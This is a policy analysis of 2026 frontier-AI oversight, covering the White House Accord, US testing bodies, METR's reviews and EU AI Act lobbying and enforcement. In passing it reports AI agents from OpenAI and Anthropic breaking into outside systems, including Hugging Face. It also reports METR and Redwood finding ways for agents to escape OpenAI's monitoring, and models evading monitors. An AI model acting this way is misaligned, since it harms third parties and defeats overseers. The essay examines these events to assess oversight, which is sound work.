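News reports on the signing do not name a drafter. The text is written in the companies' voice ("our companies"), but a White House aide could have drafted it. Reporters also disagreed about who persuaded whom. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that Trump "extracted" the agreement from the executives. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described a pact that the chief executives and the president forged together.

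By mid-September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The talks began after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay in July proposing a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

FINRA is a private organization, funded by its members, that supervises American stockbrokers. Unlike the Accord, it is not voluntary. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, FINRA can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises FINRA itself. The Accord's signatories also agreed to meet regularly to write standards for their own industry, but the Accord creates no body to enforce them.

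In his September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for more than the Accord contains. He wanted outside evaluators to have the same kind of access as employees. He later wrote that the Accord "advocated similar steps across the industry", but that description is generous, because an auditor could satisfy the third layer by visiting once a year and reading documents that the company had selected.

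The Accord closely matches what some of the companies were already doing or proposing, but it is uncertain whether their influence is the reason. Trump opposes federal AI legislation and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", so he had little reason to ask for more. The Accord is a small improvement if the alternative was no agreement at all, but it may have harmed the public if it took the pressure off Congress to pass a law.

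The signatories disagree with the administration about whether the Accord is enough. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president. Basu thought Sacks was treating the job as finished.

### Could anyone enforce a moral promise?

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences once a company makes it in public. If a developer told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls, and no auditor had, the FTC could bring an ordinary deception case. The FTC would have a stronger case against a company that said it was "committed to doing this" than against one that said companies "should" do it, because a statement about what companies ought to do is closer to an opinion than to a promise.

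When Trump talked about catching people who use frontier models for harm, he listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball noticed that he left out the FTC, the federal agency best placed to hold a company to its public statements. An FTC official confirmed the investigation of AI companies the next day, so the omission did not mean that the agency would not get involved.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they use outside assessors, and to follow those frameworks. A company that wrote the Accord's outside audit into its framework would therefore turn a moral duty into a legal one. Companies that sell shares to the public also risk lawsuits from investors if they misdescribe their safety controls.

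These laws punish false statements and broken promises. They do not let anyone decide whether an honest audit was good enough.

Courts can act without a developer's consent in other ways. Duball reports that the law firm Gerstein Harrow and the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology have filed a class action against OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. They are suing under a California law against unauthorized computer access, and argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse OpenAI. If they win, the judgment will affect a developer's budget more than any promise in the Accord. But a lawsuit like this can begin only after someone has been harmed.

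### The deadlines for auditors and standards

The Accord had no deadlines, but Reuters reported on 3 December that the White House had set some. The six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Reuters attributed the deadlines to Trump's AI task force, presumably the Super Intelligence Force he announced in October. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the audits of listed companies, so he knows how compulsory oversight works.

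The deadlines improve on the original text because the public will be able to see whether the companies meet them, at least if the companies announce whom they have hired. But the companies will choose auditors a month before anyone has settled the minimum standards, and an auditor can't estimate how much work a job involves until it knows what it must check.

Until then, the obvious standard for an audit is each company's own safety framework, and these frameworks differ a great deal in the commitments they contain. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined 12 of them using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. An auditor could use similar criteria to judge whether a company's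 controls are adequate, rather than only whether the company did what its own framework said it would.

If the signatories draft the January standards at their regular meetings, they will decide what their own auditors measure. They may still write good standards, since they know the most about how the controls fail. But a company that can veto a standard is unlikely to accept one it expects to miss.

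### Senator Warner's alternative

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to get the Senate to pass a bill for an AI Safety Board, which would have made oversight compulsory. Developers would have had to provide access to a model 45 days before releasing it, and to report incidents within 30 days or, in some cases, 72 hours. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected the same day, and the bill did not advance.

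The Senate can pass a bill without a vote by unanimous consent, but a single senator can block this by objecting. We therefore don't know how many senators would have supported Warner. Cruz's objection can be explained without lobbying, because he had already led efforts to keep AI regulation light, including the 2025 attempt to restrict state laws.

The table compares the Accord and the bill at each step between a legal duty and a penalty.

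| Step | White House Accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | None | Duties in a federal statute |
| What the government learns | Whatever companies choose to share | Access to models 45 days before release, and incident reports within fixed deadlines |
| Who examines it | The company's own staff and directors, and an outside auditor | An AI Safety Board |
| Who decides to investigate | The company | Federal officials |
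| Consequence of a breach | Embarrassment, or a case under some other law | A breach of federal law |
| Role of the courts | None under the Accord itself | Companies could challenge the government's decisions |

The second row shows the largest difference. A regulator that receives incident reports by law can compare companies and notice when one reports suspiciously little. Under the Accord, officials might learn of a dangerous model only from the news. State laws fill part of this gap, but California decided that even the attack on Hugging Face fell outside its reporting rule.

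Warner's approach also has a weakness, because early access does little good unless officials have the skill to test a model and the authority to act on the results. A Board with 45 days and a handful of specialists might have spent much of that time working out how to run the model. The bill would have needed adequate funding as well as good deadlines, and agency budgets are easy to cut later.

### The government's own tests

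The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has more experience testing models than any other federal body. The Biden administration created it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. NIST is not a regulator, so it can publish a method for testing models but can't require companies to use it.

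The institute therefore relied on agreements with developers, starting with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it its present name and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never had the power to limit them. He changed its priorities more than its authority, directing it to pay more attention to national security and foreign models and to serve as the industry's main contact in the government.

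Voluntary testing can get security flaws fixed quickly. In September 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with another technique to take control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI said that it fixed the flaws within one business day. A regulator that had to issue a formal notice and wait for a reply would have taken far longer.

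The same month, CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It didn't need DeepSeek's permission because anyone can download those models. To test an unreleased, closed American model, CAISI needs the developer's permission, and it will need it again for the next model. That gives its staff a reason to avoid embarrassing the company, even if nobody tells them to.

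The body has always been small for the job. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in 2024, less than Meta spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. If several developers finish new models in the same month, a team this small has to choose which models to examine closely, and it may depend on the developers to say which are dangerous.

In June 2026, Trump gave the government a second way to see unreleased models. His Executive Order 14409 directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for government access up to 30 days before release, according to De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. The framework is voluntary, whereas an order by President Biden had required developers to report their safety test results. Trump cancelled that requirement on his first day back in office. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the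 safety review he abolished* describes the logic of the two orders as the same, since both aim to let the government see powerful models before the public does.

The June order is also the best evidence of industry influence over voluntary oversight. A draft that Politico published on 22 May had a 90-day window. Trump was due to sign that version in late May but held back after companies and investors, including Sacks, objected. The version he signed had a 30-day window. PPC Land takes this account from Craig McDonogh, a consultant, so it is not first-hand. Still, soon after the industry objected, the text changed in the direction it wanted.

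It is harder to say whether the shorter window hurt the public. With a 90-day window, a developer that finishes a new model every two months would always have one or two waiting for release. Customers would get improvements later, including security fixes, and the delay would encourage companies to stay out of a voluntary scheme. But the attacks by AI agents that summer exposed problems that developers' own tests had missed, and testers would have had a better chance of finding such problems with three times as long. Warner's 45-day deadline was closer to the order's than to the draft's, but it would have been compulsory.

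The public can't easily judge how the framework works, because the government has not published it. In early August, officials discussed it at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. Their complaint is fair, because a large developer that helps shape an unpublished rulebook knows what testers will look for, while a small rival has to guess. Keeping the tests themselves secret makes sense, since a company could train a model to pass them, but publishing the rules about who must share what, and for how long, would not create that risk.

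### What METR could tell the public about Anthropic

Private evaluators depend on developers' consent even more than CAISI does. On 20 October 2026, METR, a research group that tests frontier models, published a review of one section of Anthropic's risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing aims it hadn't intended was low.

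METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. That reasoning is not very reassuring, because it stops holding as the models improve. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

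METR and Anthropic had agreed on what METR could see and what it could publish, and the public version left out some examples. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can't find out how much weaker, or check whether METR drew the right conclusion.

There are sensible reasons for such redactions. A detailed account of how a model evaded its monitors could help criminals, and future models might learn from it. Other industries, though, usually handle this by showing the sensitive material to an official with the authority to act on it. METR saw the examples but could do little except describe how they affected its opinion.

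Even so, the review suggests that evaluators who rely on a company's consent don't always flatter it. METR sharply criticized Anthropic while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic had given METR access knowing that this criticism was possible. Relying on consent still creates a selection problem, because a company that suspects a review will go badly can refuse it, narrow its scope or postpone it. Published reviews will therefore tend to cover the companies and topics that developers feel most comfortable about.

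### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

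These accounts may be more compatible than they sound. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work in good faith, and a company can enforce a reasonable rule in a way that frightens other employees. To decide between the accounts, an outsider would need to read the messages, the policies and the investigation's findings, and to know how OpenAI had treated similar breaches in other departments. The firings alone do not show that OpenAI was punishing anyone for raising concerns.

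They do show how much power a developer has over its evaluators' sources. An evaluator with a few weeks inside a company relies on staff to say which systems matter and where earlier tests went wrong. Even if OpenAI was completely right about these three, its remaining researchers now know that they could be fired for a mistake about what they may tell METR, so most will probably say less.

The law gives employees who report dangers little protection. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to address them. It does not cover reports to private evaluators. Employees who want legal protection must therefore go to the government, which may not understand what they're describing, or to managers, who may not want to hear it.

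On the day of the Accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about security months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. The Accord's second layer, an internal safety team, wouldn't necessarily have prevented this. By the newspaper's account, OpenAI already had people who saw the problem, but they lacked the authority to make anyone act.

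Yet OpenAI also allowed one of the most useful outside reviews so far. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week test of how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, who had deep access, found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring. They also found that when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and reward. OpenAI said the same month that it now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. No statute required OpenAI to allow the test or make the change.

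### The case for keeping it voluntary

Supporters of voluntary oversight can point to these results. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the Accord "in many ways a positive step", though it leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered. The simplest argument for the voluntary approach is speed. The six companies signed within weeks of the September dispute over slowing down, while Congress had been debating AI bills for years. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House AI task force report, so a statute based on that report might by now be obsolete too.

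Voluntary standards are easier to revise than regulations, and the people who write them understand the technical details. Companies may also be franker with someone who can't punish them. Since the 1970s, American pilots have reported their own mistakes to a confidential programme run by NASA because they would hesitate to tell the regulator that can suspend their licences.

Amodei also describes a way good practice could spread without a law. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible policy, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, those companies become much more interested in the policy. This seems plausible in an industry that competes fiercely for a small number of researchers. It works best for policies that candidates can see from outside, such as a published framework, and would do much less to improve a company's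 internal monitoring, which METR needed privileged access to assess.

Critics respond by pointing to the record of voluntary promises. In 2023, seven companies promised President Biden that outsiders would test their models before release. In 2024, more companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and a dozen did. Companies faced no penalty for breaking either set of promises. By the summer of 2026, AI agents from several of the same companies were breaking into other people's systems. The promises did not prevent these break-ins, though they may have prevented worse incidents.

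Shortly before the Accord, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, made the broader argument in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), which calls for a way to ensure that developers' decisions serve the public interest. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the costs of unsafe decisions. This point is the hardest for defenders of the Accord to answer, because a company that pays only part of the cost of an accident will spend too little on preventing it, even if its executives are honest and its auditors are good.

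*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, shows that compulsory oversight can be technically detailed too. It would put independent examiners inside AI companies, much as the Pentagon stations its own staff inside contractors' factories to watch weapons being built. The examiners would have the kind of access that METR had at OpenAI, and a company could not withdraw it after a bad report. Government agencies would first sort models by how dangerous they are, much like biosafety levels for laboratories, and would publish the categories within six months. That timetable looks ambitious for agencies short of AI specialists.

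The aviation example also supports the critics in one respect. Pilots confide in NASA, but this doesn't replace enforcement, because airlines still answer to a regulator that can ground their planes.

A law could keep most of the voluntary system's benefits. Congress could require each large developer to have an outside audit, publish a summary and give officials the full version, while leaving the technical methods to standards that experts revise every few months. The companies could hardly argue that audits are impractical, since they have agreed to hire auditors by the end of December. They wrote in the Accord that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but they gave no date for doing so, and Trump still opposes federal legislation.

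## Did industry pressure weaken the EU AI Act before it could be enforced?

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law passed in 2024, covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe, including frontier developers, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers that break the rules. By then, companies had been lobbying for about four years, first over the Act, then over a code explaining how to comply with it, and finally over amendments.

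### What the AI Office can do

Every provider of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk if training a model used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

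The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office, which can demand documents and information. The office can then test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary, according to the Commission's *Article 92* page. If it finds a problem, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict sales of the model or withdraw it from the European market.

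The European Commission's *Article 101* page sets out a maximum fine of 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only to companies with turnover below €500 million. A developer with turnover of €30 billion could face a fine of €900 million, hundreds of times the $1 million that California can seek for a violation of SB 53.

The Commission can also fine a developer for withholding information or refusing access to a model. This largely solves the circular problem that Kwon and Casper described, because the AI Office doesn't have to prove a breach before it looks for one. The Commission must still let a developer respond to its preliminary findings before imposing a fine, and the developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

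### How general-purpose models got into the Act

The Commission's original 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its use. A system that screened job applicants would be "high-risk" and have to meet strict requirements, while a spam filter would not. The proposal barely addressed models that could do both jobs. As member states' governments (acting through the Council) and the European Parliament began to fill this gap, the companies that made such models tried to keep them out of the high-risk category.

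In September 2022, OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper on the AI Act, which *TIME* published the following June. The company argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. It also objected to an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if they produced text or images that people might mistake for human work. Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to *Byte by byte* (2023) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks business lobbying in Brussels.

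That same month, the two members of the European Parliament (MEPs) leading its work on the Act proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. By June, Parliament had instead created separate duties for "foundation models" (roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models), which it did not classify as high-risk by default.

Corporate Europe Observatory presents this as a victory for lobbyists, and the result matches what OpenAI and Microsoft asked for. But the companies had a reasonable case. Axel Voss, a German conservative MEP, objected that the March proposal would cover many activities that weren't risky at all. Parliament's alternative also regulated the technology itself, against Microsoft's request.

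The evidence of industry influence is stronger on the use of outside experts. Parliament's text envisaged independent experts helping to assess foundation models. During the negotiations that followed, Microsoft asked governments to "remov[e] references to independent experts", and the US government suggested that experts "need only be 'sufficiently' independent". The final Act allows developers to test their models internally or use outsiders. This change matches Microsoft's written request and made the companies harder to check, but we lack evidence of why the negotiators agreed to it.

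### France, Germany and Italy step in

In November 2023, weeks before the final deal, France, Germany and Italy came out against binding rules for foundation models. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting in protest.

The French government hoped that Mistral, a start-up then employing 18 people, would become a European rival to OpenAI. Germany had a similar hope for its own start-up, Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French minister who had become a co-founding adviser to Mistral, wrote that the proposed rules were a de facto ban on European language models. He also helped start an open letter that warned of disproportionate costs, which 150 European companies signed.

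These governments wanted an AI industry of their own, so American companies didn't need to persuade them. Their position still helped the American companies, which would have faced the same rules. Mistral was also not fully independent of those companies. Two months after the deal, it announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment.

The three governments lost on the main point, since the December 2023 deal included binding duties for general-purpose models, extra duties for the most capable ones, and fines. Mistral did benefit from an exemption that frees open models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. The last section of Corporate Europe Observatory's report, published during the standoff, was titled "An act with no teeth left", which proved premature.

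### Meetings and money in Brussels

*Byte by byte* also counts meetings. MEPs registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023, up to 12 October, of which 185 were with companies and trade associations. Civil society groups had about one in ten. Industry had an even larger share of the 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held that year:

| Who met senior Commission officials about AI in 2023 | Meetings | Share |
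|---|---|---|
| Companies and trade associations | 84 | 87% |
| Civil society | 12 | 12% |
| Universities and research institutes | 1 | 1% |

The Parliament figures come from meeting records that the group Parltrack collected from Parliament's website. The researchers searched the meeting titles and related fields for references to AI in any language, and sorted the lobbyists using public information. This method misses meetings that MEPs did not register and meetings about AI with vague titles. It also counts a ten-minute courtesy call the same as a detailed discussion of a draft. But these problems are unlikely to explain a ratio of seven to one at the Commission.

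The same groups' spending figures come from the EU's Transparency Register, where lobbyists declare their own budgets. The technology industry declared €97 million a year in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) lists Meta as the largest spender, at €10 million, followed by Microsoft and Apple at €7 million each. Meta spent more than twice as much on federal lobbying in the United States.

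The €151 million covers lobbying on all digital subjects by 733 organisations, including phone companies and chipmakers (TechCentral.ie, 2025). AI was the most common subject in the first half of 2025, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). In those six months, large technology companies had 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with MEPs, or about three every working day (Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*).

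*The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), by the German campaign group LobbyControl, uses a narrower measure, counting only organisations that declared at least €1 million in lobbying spending. The 23 in technology had combined budgets of €73 million, up 58 percent since 2020. Lobbyists declare their spending in ranges, and LobbyControl used the bottom of each range, so the true total could be higher.

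LobbyControl's evidence suggests that over-declared spending has been a larger problem than under-declared spending, although the group worries most about companies that declare too little. After it complained about suspicious entries in 2025, the register's staff removed them or had organisations correct them, which added about €2.5 million to declared spending and took away about €45 million. The group now leaves out entries that look implausibly high, which makes its 2026 figure more reliable than a simple total from the register.

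### Who had access to the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers to assess systemic risks but leaves the details of which risks to look for, and how, to a Code of Practice. The Code is voluntary, but following it is an accepted way to show compliance with the Act. Developers that don't follow it must convince the AI Office by other means. Anyone who influenced the Code would therefore also influence how the Act was enforced in practice.

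The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the Code, starting in September 2024, with comments from about 1,000 participants. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reports that participants were treated differently, with companies that develop models getting their own workshops with the experts leading the drafting. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of those invited.

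Most other participants had to submit questions in advance through an online tool and vote for the ones they liked. They couldn't unmute themselves in meetings and could react only with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop after the third draft. According to one participant, officials told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

A Commission spokesperson replied that no one had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That is hard to reconcile with workshops open only to developers. The Commission could have made a stronger case by pointing out that the Act itself allows the AI Office to invite developers to help draw up the Code, and gives civil society only a supporting role. Developers also know which tests are technically possible.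 Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered developers, which was true, but this mattered less because developers had private meetings.

The consultants who helped run the process had industry links too. One of them, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award during the drafting. Campaigners took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions (Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Insiders said the consultants mostly organised meetings and summarised comments. They could have left things out of those summaries, but nobody has pointed to a passage in the Code that they changed.

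In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access as drafting of the code neared its end.

### What changed between drafts

The table lists three provisions that companies disliked and what became of each. Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation came out in April 2025, so it covers only the first two columns.

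| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess | Moved to a list of optional risks | Not on the list of risks every developer must assess, but developers must look for further risks, including to fundamental rights |
| Copyright in data obtained from others | Developers must carry out "copyright due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain information | No such measure |
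| Uses of a model that infringe copyright | Prohibited | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk | Developers must prohibit them in their terms and build in safeguards |

The change on discrimination is the best documented. Google and Microsoft requested it in identical wording in papers they sent to member states, and the third draft adopted it. Eight current and former MEPs then expressed "great concern" to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. A group of MEPs urged her to reject, if necessary, any Code that failed to protect fundamental rights and democracy from systemic risks, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

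There was also a legal argument for the change. The Act defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and illegal discrimination is arguably not specific to them, because much simpler systems can also discriminate on a large scale. But the same definition explicitly includes harm to fundamental rights. The drafters could reasonably have chosen either option, and they chose the one that two of the largest developers had requested.

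The final Code reversed some of the earlier weakening. Developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks in five areas, including fundamental rights. Birhane and colleagues write that successive drafts diluted the Code until human rights protections became optional. That is a fair description of the third draft but too strong for the final text, which requires developers to look for risks to fundamental rights but gives them a lot of discretion in deciding whether any exist.

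The provisions on outside evaluation were weakened less. A participant from an AI governance nonprofit said the industry resisted them, but much less fiercely than it resisted the copyright measures. The final Code requires developers to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searched for evaluators and found none. The second exception gives developers an incentive to search half-heartedly. Even so, the Code requires more outside evaluation than any US law in force and more than the Act, from which Microsoft had wanted to remove independent experts.

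Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code went far beyond the Act. The companies' main leverage had been their power to refuse. One civil society participant said that the Code would be "a joke" without their signatures, so the drafters had to give them enough to get them to sign. Critics were divided. According to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), the general message from European industry was that both the Act and the Code went too far.

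One dispute can be tested against the statute, as Carpenter suggested. The Act requires developers to document the energy used to develop a model. Google, Meta and Microsoft had all objected to environmental reporting in 2023. An MEP complained that the Code makes exceptions to the requirement, and in February 2026 the European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry (Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*). If the MEP is right, the Commission has approved a Code that excuses companies from a duty that legislators gave them. That would be stronger evidence of capture than anything in the comparison of drafts, although the energy records have little to do with safety.

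### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025, before most of the Act had taken effect, the Commission proposed amending it through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compared the package with industry papers and concluded that it closely mirrored them. The table also shows what the EU adopted in July 2026.

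| Subject | What industry wanted | Proposed in November 2025 | Adopted in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for high-risk systems, due from August 2026 | A delay until at least 12 months after standards or guidance were ready | A delay until standards were ready, or until December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest | A delay to those two dates |
| Public register of systems that companies exempt from the high-risk rules | Abolition | Abolition | Kept |
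| Use of sensitive personal data to detect bias | Permission for all AI systems | Wider permission | Wider permission |
| Duties on general-purpose models | Meta wanted to pause the whole Act | No delay | No delay |
| AI Office's powers | – | Wider | Wider |

Industry got most of what it asked for on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or sets credit scores. Google, Microsoft and Meta sell or supply some of these systems, so they benefit from the delay. But Parliament and the Council restored the register, which matters because companies decide for themselves whether their systems are exempt. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that they also added new bans.

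The Omnibus did not reduce the main duties of frontier developers. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July, and the Commission's power to fine those developers began six days later, as planned. The amendments also gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for supervising AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. ChatGPT is one example. A developer might welcome having one supervisor instead of 27 national ones, but the change also makes the supervisor stronger.

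Critics who say that the Omnibus gutted the AI Act are therefore mostly talking about other parts of the Act. LobbyControl reports that Meta still complained, in a later paper for the Irish government, that the Omnibus "falls significantly short" and again asked for a pause.

### Other reasons for the delay

Industry had unusual access while the Commission was preparing the Omnibus. The Commission held five workshops, which it called "reality checks", for 138 participants, of whom 114 represented companies and nine represented civil society. A workshop on the burden of complying with a law will naturally attract the people who have to comply, and it will produce a long list of burdens with few people present to explain the purpose of the rules.

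But the Commission had its own reasons. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on why Europe's economy was falling behind, and he singled out the AI Act and data protection law. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had asked for the report and built much of her second term around it. Some governments also wanted more time, and in June 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause.

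The technical standards were late as well, because the European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline. Companies that make high-risk systems need the standards to find out, for example, how accurate a system has to be. Without them, a company could have spent heavily on compliance and still got it wrong. This is a good reason for a delay, but it isn't entirely separate from industry influence. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) found that companies and their consultants dominated the committee writing the standards, and that civil society made up only 9 percent of its members. There is no good evidence that those companies worked slowly on purpose, and committees that need consensus are often slow.

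US trade pressure is the hardest cause to separate from lobbying. President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose technology rules hurt American companies, and in April 2025 the US mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter objecting to the Code. That February, Meta's chief lobbyist, Joel Kaplan, had said at a security conference in Munich that the company would turn to Trump when it felt EU rules discriminated against it. But Trump had his own trade disputes with the EU, so he might have made the threats even without lobbying.

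The Commission delayed the rules that thousands of European businesses would have had to follow, and for which the standards weren't ready. If American developers had controlled the outcome, the duties on general-purpose models would have been a more obvious target, since they affect those developers most. The choice of rules to delay therefore fits Draghi's concerns and the missing standards better than it fits a campaign run by American developers. American companies still helped create the pressure for a delay, and benefited from it.

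### The AI Office's first test

The AI Office needs staff who can use its powers. In 2025 the Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff, but many of them fund research, promote AI or advise on other parts of the Act. The technology industry has about 890 full-time lobbyists in Brussels, according to Digital Watch. They also work on many subjects, but the difference in numbers suggests that the industry can follow the details more closely than the Office can. The Office can hire outside experts, but many of the best ones work for developers or depend on access to them.

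The Act's first case is a difficult one. In October 2026, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. It wanted more detail about the break-ins and whether they had affected anyone based in the EU. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported on the inquiry and on lawyers' doubts that the Act covered the incidents.

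*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission itself says only that it has sent the requests and is assessing the replies. Opening a case would not mean that it had found a breach.

The dispute depends on two exemptions for research. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline* (2026) shows that the first covers models that exist only for scientific research and development. This fits poorly with models built to be sold. The second exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. It gives the companies a much better defence, because both were testing their models when the incidents happened.

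The Commission has at least three possible answers. First, the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use, which would make little sense if nothing before the sale counted. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Second, the Commission could look for a model that was already on sale in Europe when the company tested it, which would make the second exemption much harder to invoke. Third, it could avoid the question of testing by asking whether the companies reported the incidents in time. Both signed the Code, which gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

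Timing could help OpenAI in particular, because its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. OpenAI could argue that a fine would punish it retroactively. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that the company's risk assessment was still inadequate after 2 August.

Political pressure could matter as much as the legal arguments. According to LobbyControl, von der Leyen stepped in to postpone a €1 billion fine against Google under a different EU law in March 2026, reportedly to avoid American retaliation. She could do the same for OpenAI or Anthropic without either company asking her to. However, the FTC is investigating both companies too, which makes it more awkward for the US government to call a European investigation an attack on American business.

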